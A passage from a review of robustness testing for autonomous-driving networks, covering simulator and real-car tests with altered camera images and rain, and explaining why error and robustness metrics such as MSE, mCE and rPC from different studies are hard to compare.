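Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, also found that darkness impairs driving more than rain does. They used VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from real recordings, and varied the area type, season, weather, time of day and traffic type. On average across their networks, changing from dry weather to rain reduced closed-loop success by 6.9%, while changing from day to night reduced it by 31%.

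The figure for rain is small, but each run lasts only 200 steps at 30 steps per second, or less than seven seconds. That is long enough for a bad steering error to take the car off the road, but a slow drift may not show. Mallak and Maalouf call the rain "light" in one place and "moderate" in another, and give no rainfall rate.

Some of their results also suggest that the rainy scenes differed from the dry ones in more than the rain. One network, trained on rural roads in dry summer daylight, succeeded in 60.6% of runs on urban roads by day, 80.7% in rain and 84.8% at night. Rain and darkness are unlikely to make city driving easier, so the rainy and night-time recordings probably happened to show easier streets. If so, the average drops of 6.9% and 31% also include differences between streets, which could have raised or lowered either figure.

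The networks also differed widely around the night average. The one just described uses image features from BLIP-2, a large model pretrained on images and text from the internet, and it lost only about eight points at night on rural roads. But it takes more than two seconds to process each image, which is far too long for driving. A network with features from DINO, another pretrained model, averaged 84% over all the changed conditions and took about 40 milliseconds per image. A plain convolutional network of the kind used in most DeepTest-style evaluations averaged 40%.

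Neither simulator experiment directly shows whether offline errors predict driving. Lambertenghi's team published no offline steering errors for DAVE-2, and Mallak and Maalouf compare conditions by their closed-loop scores. A direct test would measure the same network's offline steering errors and its driving, preferably in a real car, under the same alterations.

### Altered images in a full-size car

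Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested how altered camera images affect the driving of a real Volkswagen Passat. They used a 450-metre public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that stick out into the driving lane, and trained a network similar to DAVE-2 on 150 drives along it. A computer in the car altered each camera image before passing it to the network, which steered the car at 20 km/h.

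For the offline test, they applied the same alterations to a two-minute recording of the street in cloudy weather. They compared the network's outputs with its own outputs on the clean images, not with a human's steering. The angles are in radians at the steering wheel. The table gives the MSE averaged over the five levels and converts it to a typical change in degrees by taking the square root:

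| Alteration | Average MSE | Typical change at the steering wheel | Result in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.05 | 13° | finished at the highest level |
| Brightening | 0.07 | 15° | finished at the highest level |
| Darkening | 0.56 | 43° | failed at level 5, finished at level 4 |
| Synthetic raindrops | 0.80 | 51° | finished at the highest level |
| Synthetic rain | 1.26 | 64° | not driven |

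At the front wheels, the typical change is only about a fifteenth as large: under 1° for contrast and about 3° for darkening.

For contrast and brightness, the offline errors correctly ranked darkening as worse than the two mild changes, which were harmless. In the failed run, the car turned too little in a bend. A weakened response to the road would have this effect, as in the example of the halved correction, but one run isn't enough to show that this was the cause.

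The car also finished its route at the highest level of contrast, even though the contrast change had altered the steering by 82°, almost a quarter turn of the wheel, on one recorded frame.

Synthetic rain had one of the highest offline errors, but its effect on driving is unknown because Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco couldn't add it to the camera images fast enough for a driving test. The camera delivers 30 images per second, which leaves about 33 milliseconds to alter each one. Adding rain took 40 milliseconds on average and up to 138, and adding fog took 288. If the researchers had driven with the rain anyway, the network would have been steering on old images, and they couldn't have separated the effect of the rain from that of the delay.

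Outside this table, offline errors predicted driving poorly. Heavy image compression gave an average MSE of 0.35 and made the car fail at levels 3, 4 and 5. Equalising the brightness values, as Chauffeur does, gave a higher MSE of 0.65, but the car finished at the highest level. A filter that keeps only fine detail gave an MSE of 0.10, but the car had a collision after 96% of the route.

Across all the camera alterations, the rank correlation between offline MSE and failure rate was 0.56. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco also listed the five worst combinations of alteration and level in each kind of test, and the two lists did not overlap. They conclude that offline measurements are only a limited guide to how the car will behave.

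The lack of overlap between the lists could be an accident of how ties were broken, which makes it weaker evidence than it seems. The total number of runs suggests that the car drove nearly every combination just once, so nearly every failure rate is either 0% or 100%. About three dozen combinations ended in failure, and they all tie for worst. Five combinations picked at random from 36 would include none of a given set of five about 45% of the time.

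A simple cut-off at an average MSE of 1 predicts driving failures better than the lists suggest. The car drove with six alterations above that cut-off, including sun glare and frost, and failed at the highest level of each. It also failed with at least nine of the 30 or so alterations below it. This matches Ul Haq's simulator experiments, where large offline errors reliably predicted poor driving, but small ones did not rule it out. The synthetic rain had an MSE of 1.26, so by this rule the car would probably have failed in it too.

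The team also tested a system that detects obstacles with a laser scanner and plans a path around them. Here too, small losses offline could be serious on the road. The system kept 91% of its detections on average in simulated rain, but the car failed at all three rain levels tested. When laser points were removed at random, the system kept only 74% of its detections, yet the car finished even at the highest level of removal.

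The timing of lost detections may matter more than their number. The team saw detections of parked vehicles disappear and reappear between scans, and a planner may steer into a car if its detection is missing at the wrong moment. However, the rain was a crude approximation, because more physical simulations were too slow to run in the car.

### Synthetic and real raindrops

In the car tests, synthetic raindrops didn't stop the car even at the highest level. With real raindrops, the same network failed in all three runs, after covering between 35% and 61% of the route. It collided once and steered too sharply twice.

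Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco tested the synthetic drops on a shorter route than the other test used. It starts 70 metres further along the street and has two turns instead of three. The full route's extra length probably doesn't explain the failures there. The earliest came about 160 metres in, well past the start of the shorter route, and the network finished the full route in all three runs in normal conditions.

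Results with synthetic and real drops may differ because PerturbationDrive's drops don't bend light as real ones do. The street may also have been wetter and the sky darker when the drops were real. The network failed two out of three runs on a wet street. The synthetic test added only drops, so success in it is weak evidence about driving in rain.

The team then fine-tuned the network. They made one altered copy of each training image, with a random alteration at a random level, and trained on the copies together with the originals. They drove the two versions alternately, so that both met much the same weather:

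| Real conditions | Original network: runs finished | Fine-tuned network: runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet street | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun or glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Across the four difficult conditions, with three runs in each, the original network finished one run of 12 and the fine-tuned network finished all 12. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, although three runs are too few to prove much about any single condition.

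This is also cleaner evidence than the 2025 simulator result that training on altered images helps. Fine-tuning added only altered copies of images the network already had, with no new roads or examples of recovering from its own mistakes. The fine-tuned network did get more training in total, and the team didn't train a third network for equally long on clean images to check whether the extra training explained the improvement. But more training on clean images seems unlikely to help a network handle mud and raindrops.

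The synthetic drops were therefore a poor test of whether the original network could drive in real rain, but altered images of many kinds, most of them nothing like rain, were good training for it. A test has to resemble real conditions to predict performance in them, but training only has to stop the network from relying on details that bad weather removes. The detectors that improved in real rain after training on plain noise also support this explanation, although their scores stayed very low.

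Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco trained and tested the network on the same 450 metres of street, so it's unclear how far the result extends beyond it. They trained it on autumn drives and tested it in winter, with different parked cars, so it can't have memorised every scene. But it may have learned where the curves are from buildings and trees, and it couldn't rely on those landmarks when the view was poor on an unfamiliar street.

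The low speed also made the task easier. When a steering error lasts for a given time, the sideways shift it causes grows with the square of the speed, so the shift would be more than six times as large at 50 km/h as at the 20 km/h used in these tests. An error that the car recovered from on this street could put it into the opposite lane on a faster road.

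## Can results from different studies be compared?

Figures from two studies are comparable if both used the same images, alterations and score, which is rare. For example, YOLOv3 lost 30% of its AP when Volk and colleagues tested it in rain with changed brightness, and Epoch's steering error rose by 30% when DeepTest added rain as a Photoshop overlay. The percentages match by coincidence, because the studies altered the images differently and one measured detection while the other measured steering. Comparisons within a single study are much more reliable.

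### Why the figures don't line up

We often can't tell from an alteration's name what happened to the image. Khandal and Vidyarthi (2021), in *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving*, tested a KITTI-trained YOLOv3 detector on images with simulated fog, snow and sun flare. Their fog blurred all pixels evenly, and their snow turned random pixels white. Other researchers would call these blur and noise.

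Severity levels are also hard to compare between studies. Khandal and Vidyarthi used low, medium and high, but their AP in low and medium snow is identical to three decimal places for every object class. Either the two settings produced the same images or somebody copied the results. Even carefully chosen levels, such as PerturbationDrive's and ImageNet-C's, don't match.

Many studies also vary brightness or contrast in only one direction. DeepTest's fixed settings and ImageNet-C only brighten images, and they change contrast in opposite directions. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) uses a better scale, which puts the original video at zero, darker versions at negative levels and brighter ones at positive levels. Readers can then see whether a detector fails only on darker or only on brighter video, unless the two sets of results are averaged together.

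Steering studies differ in what they measure error against. Suppose a driver steers 4°, and a network outputs 6° on the clean image and 4° in rain. Rain has reduced the error from 2° to zero relative to the driver, but has caused an error of 2° relative to the network's own clean output. PerturbationDrive can make either comparison, as Leonhard and colleagues explain, so even two results from the same tool may not be comparable.

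We can't convert one kind of error into the other without the individual outputs. For example, if Epoch's typical error was 0.10 on clean frames and 0.13 on the same frames in rain, the rain may have changed its output by anything from 0.03 to 0.23, or about 0.8° to 5.8° on DeepTest's scale.

A relative change also depends on the starting score. Chauffeur's published RMSE on clean images is 0.058, but Ul Haq and colleagues measured 0.092. If rain raised the error to 0.12, the increase would be 107% over the published score and 30% over the measured one.

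We can't compare DeepTest's counts of violations with other studies' failure rates at all, because the counts have no denominator.

Finally, some networks were trained on images from the test route, or even on the test images themselves. Khandal and Vidyarthi trained their detector on 7,481 KITTI images, which is every image with public labels. Unless they labelled more images themselves, they tested it on its own training images, which could explain an AP of 100% for cars in low snow. We can't correct for this, because training on the test images could raise the clean score, the altered score or both.

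### Converting a steering error

Tian and colleagues give Epoch's MSE as 0.10 on the original images and 0.13 in rain, a rise of 30%. To compare this with a study that reports root mean squared error (RMSE), we take the square roots:

√0.10 ≈ 0.316 and √0.13 ≈ 0.361

The rise is now 14%, although the network's steering is exactly the same.

But as explained earlier, DeepTest's "MSE" values are probably already RMSEs. In that case, the RMSE rose by 30%, and the true MSE rose by 69%, from 0.0100 to 0.0169. The same two published numbers can therefore mean a rise of 14%, 30% or 69%. Relative changes still avoid the problem of units, because converting both errors from radians to degrees doesn't change their ratio.

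Percentage changes in errors and in scores aren't equivalent. A steering error can grow by more than 100%, while a detector can lose at most 100% of its average precision (AP). For a single classifier, a fall in accuracy from 98% to 96% lowers the score by about 2% but doubles the error rate.

### Which results can be read against each other?

The table collects eight results from earlier sections. The relative change compares each altered result with the same network's result on clean images.

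| Network | Images | Change | Strength | Score | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | Udacity footage | Photoshop rain | not given | steering "MSE" | error up 30% |
| Faster R-CNN | KITTI, altered by Volk and colleagues | rain, brightness and lens drops | 0–80 mm per hour, 25–200% brightness | AP, 2D boxes | down 18% |
| YOLOv3 | KITTI, altered by Volk and colleagues | rain, brightness and lens drops | 0–80 mm per hour, 25–200% brightness | AP, 2D boxes | down 30% |
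| EPNet | KITTI, altered by Dong and colleagues | rain on image and laser scan | average of five levels | AP, 3D boxes | down 56% |
| EPNet | KITTI, altered by Gao and colleagues | rain on image and laser scan | average of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour | AP, 3D boxes | down 29% |
| SegFormer | Virtual KITTI | rendered rain | one setting | average IoU | down 42% |
| SegFormer | Virtual KITTI | higher contrast | average of five levels | average IoU | almost none |
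| DAVE-2 | Donkey Car simulator | higher contrast | average of five levels | runs finished | down 48% |

Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 can be compared directly because Volk and colleagues tested both on the same altered images and scored them the same way. YOLOv3's score fell more than Faster R-CNN's.

EPNet lost 29% in the simulated rain of Gao and colleagues and 56% in that of Dong and colleagues. Both results are for the same detector, so they compare the rain simulations. Comparing different detectors across the two studies can mislead. SECOND, which uses only a laser scanner, lost 36% in the rain of Dong and colleagues, less than EPNet did in the same rain, which suggests that adding a camera makes the loss larger. Comparing SECOND's 36% with EPNet's 29% from Gao and colleagues would suggest the opposite.

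The two SegFormer results come from the same network and scene, so they show that rendered rain did far more harm than this contrast filter at these settings. Nobody matched the strengths of the two effects, so the results don't show that rain is worse than contrast changes in general.

SegFormer and DAVE-2 were tested with the same contrast filter, but we can't conclude that DAVE-2 is 48 percentage points less robust, because a single bad stretch of steering can end a run, while a badly labelled patch of road only slightly lowers an average IoU. The table has no result comparable to Epoch's.

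### Mean corruption error and relative performance

Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a summary score for ImageNet-C called mean corruption error, or mCE. For each kind of alteration, they first calculate a corruption error (CE):

CE = (sum of the network's error rates at levels 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at levels 1 to 5)

The mCE is the average CE over all 15 alterations, and lower is better. Each CE is a network's errors divided by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier used as a baseline. Dividing adjusts for some alterations being harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than brightening does.

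Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do". This is true if every study uses the same one, but a different baseline weights the alterations differently and could change the ranking.

The mCE can also be misleading for someone who only cares about brightness and contrast, because these are just two of the 15 alterations it averages. SqueezeNet, a small classifier, has an mCE of 104.4%, which looks worse than AlexNet's 100% (set by definition). Yet SqueezeNet does slightly better than AlexNet on both brightness and contrast, with CEs of 97% and 98%. Its mCE is higher partly because its CE for JPEG compression is 134%.

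Even studies that use the same formula may not use the same test images. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways. It reports the plain average error alongside the mCE, which is useful because a plain average needs no baseline.

For detectors, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied ImageNet-C's 15 alterations to three collections of labelled images. They use two scores:

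mPC = average score over all alterations and levels

rPC = mPC / score on clean images

Here mPC stands for mean performance under corruption and rPC for relative performance under corruption. An rPC of 60% means an average relative drop of 40%.

Corruption error and rPC can rank two networks in opposite orders. In the rain of Dong and colleagues, the camera-only detector SMOKE falls from 7.1% AP to 3.9%, and Focals Conv, which also uses a laser scanner, falls from 85.9% to 41.3%. If we apply both formulas to rain alone, treat 100% minus AP as the error and use SECOND (52.6% in rain) as the baseline, we get:

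| Detector | rPC (higher is better) | CE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SMOKE | 3.9 / 7.1 = 55% | 96.1 / 47.4 = 203% |
| Focals Conv | 41.3 / 85.9 = 48% | 58.7 / 47.4 = 124% |

SMOKE is more robust by rPC because it keeps a larger share of its score, but that score was close to zero to begin with. Focals Conv is far better by CE, and would be with any other baseline, because the baseline affects both detectors equally when there is only one alteration.

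Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar conflict among classifiers. ResNet, a later and more accurate design, has a much lower mCE than AlexNet. They also calculated a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error to count only the errors that the alterations add. By that measure, ResNet seemed less robust than AlexNet.

A higher rPC doesn't always mean that a network lost fewer points. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN with four different backbones, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. From the weakest backbone to the strongest, the clean score rose from 36.3% to 41.3%, and the rPC, the share of the clean score kept on altered images, rose from 50.2% to 56.6%. But all four versions lost about 18 points, so the stronger backbones kept a larger share only because they started higher. Michaelis and colleagues count the higher rPC as greater robustness,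 which is reasonable if the share kept is what matters.

The rPC also depends on the images. With the same alterations and levels, Faster R-CNN's rPC was 50.2% on COCO but only 33.4% on Cityscapes, although its clean scores were almost the same (36.3% and 36.4%). Cityscapes contains many small objects, which are probably easier to miss in altered images. So if one detector keeps 50% of its score on COCO and another keeps 40% on KITTI, we can't tell which is more robust.

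Summary scores are easiest to reuse when the study also publishes the numbers behind them. Khandal and Vidyarthi report a score of 1.75 for their detector, which exceeds the AP maximum of 1 because they added the results for three levels instead of averaging them. They list the individual results, so we can divide the total by 3 to get an mPC of about 58%. We would also need the score on clean images to calculate an rPC.

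### Measuring brightness and contrast in the images themselves

Another way to compare studies is to ignore the names and level numbers and measure the altered images. The mean pixel value describes overall brightness. Root-mean-square (RMS) contrast describes how far the pixels spread around that mean:

RMS contrast = √(average of (pixel − mean)²)

The table applies this to the four grey pixels from the section on altering images, using settings from several studies:

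| Change | Pixels | Mean | RMS contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 60, 120, 200 | 100 | 68 |
| DeepTest brightness, β = 100 | 120, 160, 220, 255 | 189 | 52 |
| DeepTest contrast, α = 3 | 60, 180, 255, 255 | 188 | 80 |
| ImageNet-C contrast, level 1 | 68, 84, 108, 140 | 100 | 27 |
| ImageNet-C contrast, level 5 | 96, 98, 101, 105 | 100 | 3 |
| Volk and colleagues, 25% brightness | 5, 15, 30, 50 | 25 | 17 |

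The labels "brightness" and "contrast" do not show that a change in brightness can also lower contrast. Darkening to 25% lowers the contrast of these pixels more than ImageNet-C's mildest "contrast" setting does, so a detector that fails in the dark images of Volk and colleagues may be failing because of low contrast. DeepTest's brightness setting also lowers contrast, through clipping.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, used measurements like these to sort 5,917 real street images. Their main question was whether eight detectors miss some groups of pedestrians more often than others. For brightness, they took the largest of each pixel's three colour numbers and averaged it over the image. The averages ran from 10 to 166, and they cut this range into five equal steps of 31.2. They did the same with RMS contrast, after converting the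 images to grey:

| Measurement | Group 1 (lowest) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 189 images | 1,128 | 3,166 | 1,318 | 116 |
| Contrast | 246 images | 1,523 | 2,383 | 1,667 | 98 |

The detectors missed the most pedestrians in the darkest group. Contrast had no such clear effect. In a later version of the study, which used three contrast groups, the detectors missed 26.0% of adults in the lowest-contrast group, 23.1% in the middle group and 23.5% in the highest.

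Groups like these help show how extreme an artificial test is. If an image has an average brightness of 100, darkening it to 25% of that puts it in the darkest group, with about 3% of the real images. Adding β = 100 could raise its average to about 189, brighter than any of the 5,917 real images. The Udacity camera may have produced brighter images than the cameras in this study, but DeepTest's strongest setting probably makes images much brighter than those taken in ordinary daylight.

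Two images with the same average brightness can pose very different problems. The detectors missed 22% of adults by day and 42% at night, but darkening daytime images to the average brightness of the night images might not have the same effect, because darkening doesn't reproduce night conditions.

Mean brightness and RMS contrast also ignore where the pixels are. Shuffling all the pixels in an image would leave both values unchanged, although no network could then find a car in it. This makes them unsuitable for measuring rain, because its streaks can break up edges across the image while barely changing either value.

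A steering network may depend mostly on the contrast between the lane markings and the road. *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure* (2024) measures this local contrast with the Michelson ratio:

(brighter − darker) / (brighter + darker)

It concludes that, in poor visibility, the driver-assistance software it tested depended strongly on how visible the markings were. With pixel values as a rough stand-in for light, the lane marking from the earlier example (220 on concrete at 170) has a ratio of 50/390, or about 0.13. Adding 100 reduces the ratio to zero, even if the contrast of the whole image hardly changes.

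Local contrast isn't always the cause of a failure. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) measured the contrast within the image patch around each pedestrian and found that small size was the main problem. Small pedestrians often had low contrast too, but when the study examined the factors separately, contrast was a poor indicator of detection errors. However, these were natural differences in contrast between pedestrians, probably much milder than the loss of contrast in ImageNet-C's flattest images.

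### Estimating the effect of combined changes

Even with a common scale for each image change, studies combine changes differently. The method in *TestifAI* estimates how well a network performs under any combination of chosen changes and levels. Its robustness score is the share of test images that the network still gets right.

Multiplying the scores for single alterations gives their combined effect only if the alterations act independently. A network that kept 90% of its performance under blur, 80% under low contrast and 70% under noise would then keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, under all three. But blur and low contrast both weaken edges, so their combined effect could be quite different. TestifAI therefore tests pairs as well as single alterations before its second model, a random forest (a large group of decision trees), predicts the results for the other combinations. Four alterations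 at five levels each give 1,296 combinations, including the clean images, and only 171 of them (13%) involve two alterations or fewer.

One of the five tests used YOLOv11 on 1,000 Udacity driving images, altered with DeepTest's brightness and contrast changes, along with shifting and enlarging. Across all five tests, the reported error for groups of combinations was below 7%. Many of those groups include combinations that the tool had measured directly, which makes prediction easier. For a group with all three alterations at level 3 or higher, where every score was a prediction, the error reached about 11 percentage points in the worst case.

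A tester can also ask for the average score over a chosen range, such as β up to 60 and α up to 2.1. Two studies that tested different ranges could then compare their averages over the part they share, though they would still need the same formulas and similar images. The average gives every combination of α and β equal weight, so it doesn't estimate how often a network would fail on real roads.

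Some combinations may make the scene unrecognisable, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show a flaw in the network. *TestifAI* uses the Kernel Inception Distance to look for such cases. This measure is related to the Fréchet Inception Distance, which Shen and colleagues used for steering networks. But some images with the same distance were recognisable and others weren't, so people still have to look at the images before deciding which combinations to include.

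The predictions also apply only to the range of settings tested. The driving test uses DeepTest's settings, which only increase brightness and contrast, so we can't use its results to predict how YOLOv11 would perform at dusk or under a flat grey sky.
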